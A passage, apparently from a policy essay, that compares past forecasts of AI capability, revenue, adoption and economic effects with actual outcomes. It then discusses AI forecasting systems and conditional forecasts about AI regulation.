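| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
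| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

The misses were largest for what models can do, smaller for how much people use them, and absent for the economy as a whole. Rules depend on institutions, as the economy does, so forecasts that they will change slowly may deserve more trust than forecasts of slow technical progress. This inference rests on five rows, and Todd did not score any forecasts of regulation. If it is right, a three-year wait for a rule will cover more technical change than most people expected when they judged three years acceptable.

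AI may soon make such forecasts easier to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but in November 2026 *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that specialized AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Conditional forecasts, such as how much one event would change the chance of another, were still an open problem. Most of policymakers' questions about oversight are conditional, for example how much a serious AI accident would raise the probability of a federal statute by February 2028. The clinical cases can't answer that question, because none of their checks followed a single dramatic accident.
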